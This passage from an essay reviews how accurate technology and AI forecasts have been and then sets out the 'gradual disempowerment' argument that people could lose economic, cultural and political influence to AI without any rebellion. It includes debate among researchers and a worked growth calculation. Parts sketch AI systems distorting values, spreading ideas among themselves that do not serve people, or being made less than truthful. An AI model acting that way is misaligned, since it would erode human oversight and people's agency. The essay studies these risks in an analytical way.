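Carie Mullins, a co-author of that study, later ran a larger one, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). She checked 435 forecasts of ten years or more from sources such as NASA, the United Nations and the Club of Rome, covering population, energy and the economy as well as technology. About 35% succeeded, again allowing 30% either way. Forecasts that extended a quantitative trend succeeded 48% of the time, and those based on expert opinion only 16%, below the 21% she estimated for random guessing. The gap between expert opinion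 and guessing could be due to chance, but the results give no reason to think that the experts did better than guessing.

Unlike the earlier study, this one found that forecasts of more than twenty years were as accurate as forecasts of ten. But it allowed larger errors for longer forecasts, which makes the result less impressive. A ten-year forecast could miss by three years and still count as correct, and a thirty-year forecast could miss by nine.

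The forecasts were again too early about as often as they were too late, but Mullins could measure timing only for events that had happened. This limitation matters most for the expert forecasts, nearly all of which came from a 1964 report by the think tank RAND. The events that did occur came about six years sooner than the experts had predicted, but that average covers only 19 of the 61 expert forecasts and leaves out events that never happened. It is therefore weak evidence that technology outpaced the forecasts. Some of RAND's predictions also described things that already existed. For example, it predicted that soldiers would have a light personal rocket weapon by 1984, but the US Army had introduced the bazooka in 1942.

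The belief could still be true of technologies that nobody forecast. These leave no prediction to score, which Kott and Perconti call a profound limitation of their own study and of the field. The evidence suggests that forecast technologies arrive late, or never, at least as often as they arrive early, but we don't know how many important technologies were never forecast.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

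Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, wanted to test the predictions of people who had thought seriously about the future but were not famous for being right. He chose Isaac Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of science fiction, and commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to score the predictions in their nonfiction. In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) concluded that the three writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

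Arb's researchers searched about a third of the three writers' nonfiction for predictions involving technology. They marked each one right, wrong or ambiguous, and recorded whether it was about a technology itself or its effects on the economy or culture. The counts below cover predictions at least thirty years ahead. The figures for effects are the total minus the technology predictions, and the percentages exclude ambiguous cases.

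| Writer | Technology: right / wrong | Effects: right / wrong | Share of all predictions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 / 4 | 12 / 25 | 44% |
| Clarke | 85 / 82 | 44 / 66 | 47% |
| Heinlein | 14 / 20 | 5 / 21 | 32% |

Asimov's successes are the most impressive. In 1964 he predicted that by 2014 people would study documents and read passages from books on their phone screens, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He also wrongly expected ground vehicles to hover a foot or two above the road. Heinlein did worst on the predictions that the scorers rated most difficult, getting one right and sixteen wrong.

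Karnofsky thinks this record is good enough to justify taking careful forecasts about AI seriously, since these writers were mostly guessing with little preparation. He had an interest in the answer because he had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. His percentages also exclude the ambiguous cases. If we count those as failures, Asimov's score falls to 35%, Clarke's to 40% and Heinlein's to 28%.

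Readers disputed individual scores too. Heinlein predicted in 1949 that a continent-wide radar network run by an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb first marked this correct, partly because planes have autopilots, but agreed to change it to ambiguous when a reader objected. The same reader thought Arb had been too harsh on Heinlein's claim that space travel would come in much less than fifty years, which Arb took to mean space travel for the masses. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer used OpenAI's language models to extract and score the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles. Of the ten predictions that matched Arb's, seven got the same score, and the models were generally harsher than Arb.

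### Why some futurists score under 10%

A stricter grader gave far lower marks to well-known futurists chosen from a Wikipedia list. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 4 of 59 predictions right, or 7%, though a business partner had cited the same list when crediting him with 86%. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% right and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%.

Different grading rules explain part of the gap. The strict grader marked near misses as wrong and refused to score statements that something "may well" happen, because nothing could prove them false, whereas Arb had marked some of these as right. But the grader also thought that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein would still score much better under stricter rules, so the forecasters must differ too. Kurzweil, for example, expected nearly everything to improve exponentially. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more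 than a year to human life expectancy every year.

The result of another assessment of Kurzweil depends heavily on how the grades are combined. Volunteers graded the predictions he had made in 1999 about 2019, and Karnofsky reports that "false" and "weakly false" grades outnumbered "true" and "weakly true" ones by almost three to one, which suggests that about a quarter of the predictions were at least weakly true. The strict grader objected that volunteers had chosen which predictions to grade, so a total of all their grades doesn't measure what share of the predictions came true. When the grader averaged the grades for each prediction, only 3 of 105 rounded to "true".

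The better way to score a forecast depends on how it will be used. Someone deciding whether to build a factory needs the prediction to come true as written, and should use the strict marks. A near miss is still useful to someone who only wants to know which developments deserve attention. The lenient marks are more misleading when forecasters use them to advertise their next predictions.

The strict grader also found some better forecasters, including Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, and attributed their success to deep knowledge of their field. That explanation is plausible, but the grader had picked them from memory as people who had done well. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared a broader set of American predictions with what happened and found that expertise made little difference. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on their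 way to doing so.

### When does a trend make a good forecast?

Studies most consistently find that forecasts do better when they extend a steady, measurable trend. This would explain why computing forecasts did well in Albright's study, and Mullins found the same advantage across several subjects. Researchers who forecast AI progress rely heavily on trends in computing power and test scores for the same reason.

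But a trend can look just as steady shortly before it stops, and a trend in what engineers can build is a poor guide to what people will keep paying for. In *Future Shock* (1970), the writer Alvin Toffler pointed to the rising speed of travel, from 100 miles per hour in the 1880s to 400 in 1938 and 800 in 1958, with far higher speeds in space. Anyone who extended this trend would have expected supersonic airliners to be common by the end of the century. Engineers did build one that worked, but it was noisy and burned too much fuel, and few passengers could afford it.

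Forecast dates are unreliable even when they are based on a good trend. Among the events in Mullins's study that did happen, forecasts based on quantitative trends missed by more than five years on average, and expert forecasts by ten. A forecast that names a single year for a technology decades away is therefore more precise than this record supports. A range of dates, with some probability that the technology never arrives, would better reflect the uncertainty.

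### Are social effects harder to forecast than inventions?

Whether people keep their agency depends less on what machines can do than on how employers, governments and citizens use them. Wise found that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about technology itself. Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein each did worse on effects too. Together they got 51% of their technology predictions right but only 35% of their predictions about economic and cultural effects. In Mullins's study, economic forecasts had the lowest success rate of any subject, at 18%, though many of them were about growth and had little to do with technology.

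Predictions about society don't seem to score worse just because they are vaguer. Arb's scorers marked 13% of the predictions about effects as ambiguous, compared with 17% of those about technology. However, the vaguest social predictions may never have reached the scorers. Kott and Perconti set aside forecasts about how armies would fight, although they thought many prescient, and excluded statements such as "growing role of information" as too vague to assess.

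H. G. Wells may be an exception. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction*, the retired analyst Paul Crabtree judged 60% of the predictions in Wells's *Anticipations* (1901) extremely accurate. They included guerrilla warfare and a continuous urban region from Boston to Washington. But Wells is famous partly because he was right, so his record is weak evidence of how well an ordinary forecaster would do.

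A forecaster can get the technology right and still get its effects wrong. In 1998 Dixon correctly expected phone lines to become much cheaper, and concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. People bought mobile phones instead. Toffler made a similar mistake on a question much closer to human agency. He thought rapid change would force companies and governments to replace top-down bureaucracy with loose, temporary teams, so workers would no longer need to fear becoming cogs in a machine. Some employers do now give their staff more freedom, but others use computers to watch them more closely than any manager could in 1970. Computers made both possible, and Toffler could not have predicted which a given worker would get, even with a perfect forecast of computing power.

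## Has AI advanced faster than forecasters expected?

People have been forecasting AI since the 1950s, and for several decades their best-known mistakes were too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in 1985 they still could not tidy a room or follow a conversation.

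By the 2010s, some advances came sooner than expected. A program beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, about ten years before many experts had expected it. But that same year Ford promised to put cars without steering wheels on the road by 2021, and it didn't. A few famous cases can't show whether forecasts were more often too early or too late, in AI or in other technologies.

The first good evidence that forecasters had begun to underestimate AI progress comes from 2021. That August, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best AI test scores for the following June. The forecasters expected about 13% on MATH, a set of school competition problems, but the best model scored 50%. Their forecast was also too low for MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, but too high for a test of whether image-recognition models can withstand deliberate attempts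 to fool them. The shift to underestimation is therefore clearer for language models than for AI in general.

### What forecasters expected in 2022

Forecasters also made predictions about AI in a large tournament about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the 169 participants as 80 superforecasters, people selected for their unusual accuracy in forecasting contests, and 89 experts. They spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another, and finished at the end of October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

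By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the results AI achieved on four tests, and experts had given 24.6%. The biggest surprise was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% probability and experts 8.6%. Both groups did best on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, but even the experts had given the actual result only a 43.5% probability.

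These four results are weaker evidence than four unrelated mistakes would be. All of them depended on how fast language models would improve, so anyone who misjudged that was likely to get all four wrong.

The same forecasters expected too much of green technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both technologies, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology. Across all the questions whose answers are known, the two groups were about equally accurate.

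Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. Assuming no change would have predicted the AI test results very poorly, however.

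In the tournament, the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about the various long-run risks were all close to zero. A good record on the 38 questions therefore helps very little in judging whose estimate of human extinction to believe, and the results give no support for trusting people about AI's dangers because they foresaw its progress.

### The forecasts for 2025

Forecasts in a later survey were more accurate, at least on test scores. In late 2024 and early 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI progress to the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, notes that they were mostly junior AI professionals and expected unusually fast progress. Half of them thought that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

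| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (a strong human solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard maths problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
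| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Taken together, the benchmark forecasts were about right, though the one for Cybench was 20 points too low. The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect, but this is less impressive because OpenAI announced a model that scored 24% on that benchmark while the survey was still open. About two thirds of the forecasters answered after the announcement, according to figures in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

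The forecasters' largest error was on revenue, which they underestimated by nearly half even though they were among the most bullish people in the world about AI. Part of the reason is that the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. By the end of 2024, the three companies were already earning at a rate of about $6.4 billion a year. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion.

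Forecasters also underestimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from its models to "high". The median forecast was 30%, and OpenAI did raise the rating. According to Epoch AI, many forecasters had doubted that a model could give much help to people with only basic training.

AI Futures Project, which helped create the survey, notes that the forecasters' median date for human-level AI was 2030 and that, taken naively, the accuracy of their benchmark predictions suggests the world is on track for it. This is weak evidence because forecasters who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well. People who expect similar scores next year can still differ by decades on when human-level AI will arrive, because they disagree about how much those scores matter.

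### Is the world keeping pace with AI 2027?

The boldest well-known forecast has proved somewhat too fast. In April 2025, AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over all coding at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The group grades the scenario by estimating how fast each measured quantity is changing relative to the prediction, so a grade of 50% means half the predicted speed.

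AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that, overall, AI progressed at roughly 65% of the pace the AI 2027 scenario predicted. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. AI also sped up research at AI companies less than predicted, but OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction.

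Later in the year, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to 70–90%. Some of that increase is real, as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already found that AI coding was improving faster than the group expected. But the graders had also dropped some old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had fared badly, so the two grades are not strictly comparable. The graders are also not neutral, because they are grading their own scenario, although they did mark it down.

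Their biggest error was about public attention, which hardly rose in the survey they used. They suspect the survey measures attention poorly, because it counts only people who name technology as the country's single most important problem. They had also expected the Chinese government to merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but saw no sign that it had.

AI progress can lag behind this scenario and still be very fast. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the leading company would reach what the group calls an automated coder in mid-2027. By this the group means that the company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected, though not as fast as the boldest of them predicted.

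### The forecasts for 2026

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR who had come third in the 2025 survey, published her predictions for the year on the blog Planned Obsolescence. One was that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one number, would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of December. The top score had been rising by 15.5 points a year.

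By June the record on Epoch AI's list had reached 162, close to the pace Cotra expected. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* (Epoch AI, November 2026) then reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174. Cotra had expected a rise of 15 points in the whole year, but the record had risen about 20 since January, with seven weeks still left. The scores of leading models are typically uncertain by about three points either way, so her forecast was low but not absurd. She had extended a steady trend, as research on forecasting recommends, and the trend held until the summer.

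Her forecast for software looked too low much sooner. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The record in January was just under five hours, and Cotra predicted 24 hours by December. By February a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her forecast already seemed much too conservative. She now guessed that the true time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, though METR might not be able to measure it. The 12-hour estimate already had a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

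A larger group made a similar mistake in the spring. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey in which experts and superforecasters predicted the length of the longest tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median prediction was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a model had reached 3.1 hours.

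Test scores can rise without AI becoming much more useful, so Cotra had also named ten practical tasks. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each of the first five by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of the other five. When she scored the predictions in August in Planned Obsolescence (2026), AI was well ahead of her expectations in mathematics. Several AI systems had earned perfect marks at that summer's olympiad, and others had settled more than a dozen open research questions, which she thought met the spirit of her 20% prediction about a publishable paper. AI had also finished a Pokémon game. But she found no clear case of an AI organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, and AI was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

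Overall, she judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She added that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. By contrast, a wedding planner has to deal with problems that nobody can fully list in advance, such as a late caterer or an offended relative. Her forecasts of AI revenue ($110 billion) and public concern (2%) are for December, so nobody can score them yet.

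### When do experts expect AI to match professionals?

The spring panel also forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI strictly, as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, for no more than five times the cost of the human labour.

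The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts put a quarter of their probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Multiplying their probabilities for these dates by the 80% chance of agreement before 2100 gives a rough overall chance of 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039.

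The question also asks panellists to predict one another's opinions, which makes it easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its account of an earlier question after a critic objected to a similar framing, according to the discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which launched the panel.

The best models are now close to meeting some weaker definitions of AGI. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, written by a user with early access, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" an AGI, meaning an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. It still falls well short of people in important parts of many tasks. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which the model directed more than 1,000 AI agents for eight days and produced a working operating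 system from an empty folder. Yet the best score on a benchmark of ordinary business workflows was 53.9%.

Given that operating system, 2050 seems too late. Part of the explanation is the panel's definition of AGI, under which a single hard-to-automate occupation would be enough to delay AGI's arrival. The forecasts are also several months old. The highest score on the Epoch index rose from about 162 when the panel answered to 174 in November, an increase that would take most of a year at the usual rate of 14 points a year.

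AI Futures Project's forecasters expect much earlier dates, but for a narrower milestone and assuming nobody deliberately slows AI down. One of them gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. FutureSearch's *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that members of the same group moved their dates for AGI later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. Forecasts that shift with the last few months of news are a poor basis for plans that depend on a particular year.

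### Capability, adoption and institutional response

"How fast is AI moving?" can be a question about at least three things: capability (what the best systems can do), adoption (how widely people and organisations use AI and how much they entrust to it) and institutional response (how quickly legislatures, courts, regulators and other public bodies adapt).

People have taken up language models faster than almost any earlier technology, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025). Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that the share of American adults who say they use ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026, though the wording of the question changed in the last year. But adoption can mean anything from asking a chatbot for a recipe to letting AI decide whom a company hires. The second kind of use matters far more for agency, and it usually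 requires organisations to change how they work. Researchers who regard AI as a normal technology expect those changes to take decades.

Institutions can be even slower. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the law came into force forty months later, in August 2024. Legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models because the original proposal hardly covered them. At the same pace, a law proposed when GPT-4 was released in March 2023 would have come into force in July 2026. Between those two dates, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 126 to 162.

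Governments can also move quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The US government then restricted access to it and had lifted the restrictions by 30 June, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Officials could act this fast because they were dealing with one company and one model. Three weeks would not have been enough to reverse thousands of decisions by separate employers to replace their staff with AI.

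The order in which these changes happen can matter more to people's agency than the date of any one of them. Suppose Ruth's city uses an AI to assign flats, a job that housing officers used to do. If the city gives tenants the right to have a person review the AI's decisions while those officers still work there, Ruth can get a bad decision changed. If the city dismisses the officers and grants the same right five years later, there may be nobody left who knows how to review a decision.

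A gap between capability and adoption leaves people some bargaining power, and time to ask for protections, while organisations still depend on them. But it also favours whoever has the best systems first. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* reports that Anthropic's researchers were using Fable and a stronger unreleased model to automate much of their own work, while the public version of Fable had safeguards against its use in frontier AI development. Anthropic at first hid these safeguards from users, then disclosed them after an outcry. The company may have had good reasons for the limits, but it was deciding by itself who could use the technology to develop frontier AI.

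The forecasting record makes it risky to wait for a date before acting. Forecasters have predicted the next year's AI test scores reasonably well, revenue less well, and public attention, which elected governments often need before they act, least well. A rule doesn't have to depend on a date if it takes effect when something measurable happens. For example, Ruth's city could allow an office to let an AI make decisions only if the office keeps enough trained staff to review disputed ones, whether that happens in 2028 or 2050.

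## How could people lose influence without any AI rebelling?

Ruth could lose her say in how her city is run without anyone wanting that to happen. The housing department might bring in AI because it clears the waiting list faster, and the treasury because it costs less. If every office then let its staff go, Ruth could end up powerless even though each decision was sensible and every AI did what its operators asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity as a whole could gradually lose power in this way.

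### Why do institutions serve people at all?

The argument starts from the premise that economies, governments and other large institutions now serve human interests fairly well. *Gradual disempowerment*, a summary by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, concedes that these institutions also produce wars and pollution. But under them the human population has grown greatly, and people have become much richer and live longer.

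Kulveit and his co-authors explain how this could happen by distinguishing two kinds of influence. People exercise explicit control deliberately, when they vote or choose what to buy. They also have implicit influence because institutions need them to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas, and so can't neglect them too badly. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit (2025) says that to the extent that institutions act as the people they should serve intend, they do so mostly because people are useful to them.

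David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and another co-author, told 80,000 Hours in January 2026 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". Even North Korea's government has to feed its farmers and soldiers, and even the worst governments have killed only a minority of their people. But people who are needed can still be treated terribly. The Khmer Rouge killed roughly a fifth of all Cambodians, and slaveholders needed the people they enslaved. Being needed protects people only when they can withhold what others need from them, so Duvenaud's claim is much stronger for workers who can strike or emigrate than for people in general.

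The next premise is that AI removes institutions' need for people. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people could move to others. Advanced AI could take over thinking and deciding as well, and an institution that can do without people will serve them less well unless they compensate by controlling it explicitly. AI may also pursue an institution's targets more single-mindedly than human staff do. A loan officer sometimes bends a rule for a customer in trouble, but an AI instructed to reduce defaults might never do so.

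Kulveit and his co-authors claim that when one part of society stops serving people, others become more likely to stop too, and that people might eventually be unable to recover their influence. They think this could end in extinction if people could no longer get what they need to live. Someone could accept the earlier claims without accepting this one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* outlines a similar path but adds that depending on AI does not have to lead to disempowerment.

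### How people could lose influence over the economy

Most households live mainly on wages. If advanced AI left people little paid work, these households would have less to spend, and so less influence over what firms make, unless somebody replaced the lost income. Workers would also lose the chance to refuse instructions. An employee who won't falsify a safety record restrains a company in a small way, and that restraint would disappear if the employee were replaced by an AI agent that follows every instruction.

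The loss of influence would probably begin with people and AI working together. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that people will compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI alone. If those teams are more productive but the AI distorts the values that go into their work, important work could drift away from what people want while people are still doing it.

CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (October 2026) illustrates a later stage with a company that makes hammers. Its chief executive likes the staff and has known their families for years. Then a competitor installs robots and AI agents that work all night and cost far less than human workers. Most customers want the cheapest hammer, so the chief executive has to lay off everyone or go out of business.

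People could lose control over decisions in the same way. 80,000 Hours imagines a corporate board that tries to overrule its AI and sees the share price collapse because the AI's strategy was better. Directors who have experienced this will probably be more reluctant to try it again. Duvenaud expects people to come to see human involvement in important work as irresponsible, much as we would now see letting a child perform surgery.

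People could lose influence without becoming poor. Duvenaud thinks almost everything would become cheaper, and people might live in luxury for a long time with very little influence. He expects the danger to come later, when the machine economy has doubled so many times that land or energy becomes scarce again. Property taxes already push some older people out of houses that are bigger than they need. He imagines similar pressure on a family whose acre of land could support millions of digital minds.

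Rob Wiblin, who was interviewing Duvenaud, objected that machines could spare the Earth and give up very little, since they would have the rest of the solar system. Duvenaud replied that someone would need the power to make that promise on behalf of everyone. A single government can protect a forest full of monkeys at the edge of a city, but if the city grows one household at a time, each household next to the forest gains by taking a little more of it.

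### An illustration of competition

How quickly competition removes human oversight depends mostly on how much growth the oversight costs. The numbers here are invented to illustrate the arithmetic and are not a forecast. Suppose that firms with human oversight of their important decisions hold 90% of a market and grow 3% a year, while firms that let AI decide hold 10% and grow 8%. The overseen firms start out nine times as large as the others, and the ratio falls by a factor of 1.03/1.08 every year. The two groups are equal after *t* years, where

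9 × (1.03/1.08)ᵗ = 1, so *t* = ln 9 ÷ ln(1.08/1.03) ≈ 46.

If the firms without oversight grow 30% a year, *t* is only about 9.

In the slower case, no firm under human oversight has to shrink or change its policy. After 46 years, these firms together are almost four times their original size, and their managers might well think that human oversight is thriving.

A rule that binds every firm changes the result completely. If oversight is the only reason for the difference in growth, all firms now grow 3% a year and the overseen share stays at 100%. But a small gap in the rule matters a great deal:

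| Share of the market without oversight at the start | Years until the overseen share is half, if the others grow 8% | The same, if the others grow 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46 | 9 |
| 1% | 97 | 20 |
| None | Never | Never |

A rule that misses 1% of the market therefore only about doubles the time. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about real oversight rules, which leave gaps unless they are widely adopted. Countries also have a reason not to adopt them, because by the same arithmetic, a rival that started at the same size and grew 8% a year without the rule would be nine times as large after 46 years. An imperfect policy can still add a lot of time if it reduces the advantage of doing without people. If a tax lowered the faster growth rate from 8% to 4%, the overseen share would take more than two centuries to fall from 90% to half.

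The example depends on oversight slowing growth year after year, which may not happen in some industries. Oversight can pay for itself by catching expensive mistakes, or because customers and insurers insist on it. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at Hugging Face, told CBS News that lost skills could leave nobody able to fix an AI system when it fails. That would hurt the firms that dismissed their staff, but perhaps not until they had driven their more careful competitors out of business.

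### How people could lose influence over culture

Culture here means the beliefs, customs, stories and art that people pass on. Cultural displacement would mean that AI replaced people in making these things and deciding which of them spread.

The argument treats culture as something that evolves. People copy some ideas and drop others, and in the past a group with a sufficiently harmful culture tended to die out or lose to its neighbours. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that, by his account, rejected violence and sex. The history is more complicated, since it took a crusade and an inquisition to destroy them, but a culture that discourages both fighting and having children is unlikely to last.

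This kind of selection never guaranteed a good culture, but it tended to eliminate cultures that left people unable to work or defend themselves. If machines did the work and the fighting, a society could adopt such a culture and still grow richer and stronger. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson (2025) rejects much of the argument but agrees with this point.

AI systems can also pass ideas directly to one another, and these ideas can spread without appealing to people or benefiting them. People are also spending more time with AI, and Wiblin said he was getting close to spending half his time in the office that way. A popular chatbot's default answer to a disputed question could therefore matter a great deal, and Duvenaud compares the struggle over such answers to earlier fights over Wikipedia.

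Culture could get worse even if every AI served its user faithfully. Many viewers regret the hours they spend on short videos, and many creators would rather make something better but would lose their audience if they did. Giving each creator an AI that is good at attracting viewers would only produce more effective clickbait.

Davidson expects consumers to keep this in check. As long as people have most of the money, they decide what sells, and he thinks they will copy people who are visibly flourishing rather than those harmed by AI content. Kulveit replied that culture largely determines what consumers want, so whoever produces most of it also influences demand. Another commenter doubted that volume would matter so much. Even if pro-human groups paid for only 1% of the AI producing content, their work might be about as engaging as the rest, and people could prefer it.

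This is the hardest part of the argument to test. Advertising and addictive apps show that producers can change what people want, but persuading people to give up power they value would require a much larger change.

### How a loss in one area could spread

States depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and Kulveit and his co-authors expect a state to give its citizens less attention if it no longer needs them. Officials could lose control too, if AI systems run a public service and the officials don't understand those systems well enough to change what the service does.

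*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a conference paper, argues that economic power shapes culture and politics, and that changes in culture affect economic and political behaviour in turn. Suppose highly automated firms came to earn most of a country's income. They would pay most of the taxes, so the government would hesitate to regulate them. They could also buy most of the advertising, and a public that had often heard their case might elect politicians who removed the remaining rules. When one part of society fails people, they usually turn to another, as when voters elect a government that will break up a monopoly. That remedy stops working if people are losing influence over the government as well.

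Davidson asks why these connections wouldn't work the other way. The economy, culture and the state all serve people fairly well to begin with, so a rich public could buy the culture it wants and vote for a state that protects its income. The question is fair, because the connections amplify a change without determining its direction. One of the paper's authors replied that in the most worrying version, the winning ideas favour handing over as much power to AI as quickly as possible. Davidson accepts that ordinary economic competition could encourage such ideas even while people have plenty of money.

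### Would owners and voters still set the goals?

Davidson's main objection to the economic part of the argument is that people would own the AI. If AI does all the work, its owners receive the income, and they can have capable AI invest it for them. If AIs earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. He expects wealth to become much more concentrated, but to stay in human hands. The disagreement is over the premise that explicit control can't make up for the loss of implicit influence. That premise may be wrong, because property and votes might still give people influence when nobody needs the people who hold them.

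Kulveit replied that property rights and taxes both depend on the state to enforce them, so people without wages would rely on the state even more than they do now. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses her pension may have nothing to live on. People can also lose real influence while keeping formal control. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, though he now has very little say in how much they collect or how the government spends the money.

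Another commenter pointed out that kings lost their power in a way that looks more like a violent takeover followed by surrenders elsewhere than quiet drift. The English beheaded Charles I and overthrew James II, and the French beheaded Louis XVI, after which other monarchs had a strong reason to give way. Duvenaud's comparison with the English aristocracy is better. Aristocrats had the land and the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, and they could see it happening, but most of the new wealth went to other people. Still, many of them kept their estates for generations, roughly as Davidson would predict.

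Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, thinks property is safer than it looks, because everyone who might gain from taking it fears losing their own next. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, doubts that today's property rights would survive superintelligence, and notes that one essay relying on them also calls for aggressive wealth taxes. The deterrent Assadi describes fails when people can take one group's property without endangering their own. Settlers in North America, for example, took Indigenous land for generations while their own titles stayed fairly secure.

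Even if Davidson is right, most people would lose a great deal of influence, because he expects only a small fraction of them to own significant capital. The future he describes therefore wouldn't preserve agency for most people. He and Kulveit disagree mainly about whether the few people at the top would keep control, which is important but isn't the question that matters most to Ruth.

### Could AI warn people in time?

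If AI were truthful and on people's side, it could tell them what they were about to lose. Davidson thinks this would protect at least the most powerful people. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so perhaps a few dozen people would have to agree, and their AI advisers could warn them and help them negotiate. He also thinks people could respond to problems as they appeared, because the loss would be gradual. So even if institutions stop needing people, he doubts that competition would make everyone hand over control despite such warnings.

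Duvenaud calls good AI advice the biggest reason for hope but doubts it would be enough. People can see a war coming and still fail to prevent it, and leaders already often choose bad advisers when better ones are available. One of his co-authors adds that any agreement has to divide the gains from cooperation, usually with no obviously correct way to divide them.

Ordinary people might not have such advisers. A government has good reason to stop AI from helping citizens organise an effective protest against it, and could keep the fully loyal versions for itself. Davidson, making the best case for the other side, suggests that companies might stop offering truthful AI on some subjects because it makes them look bad.

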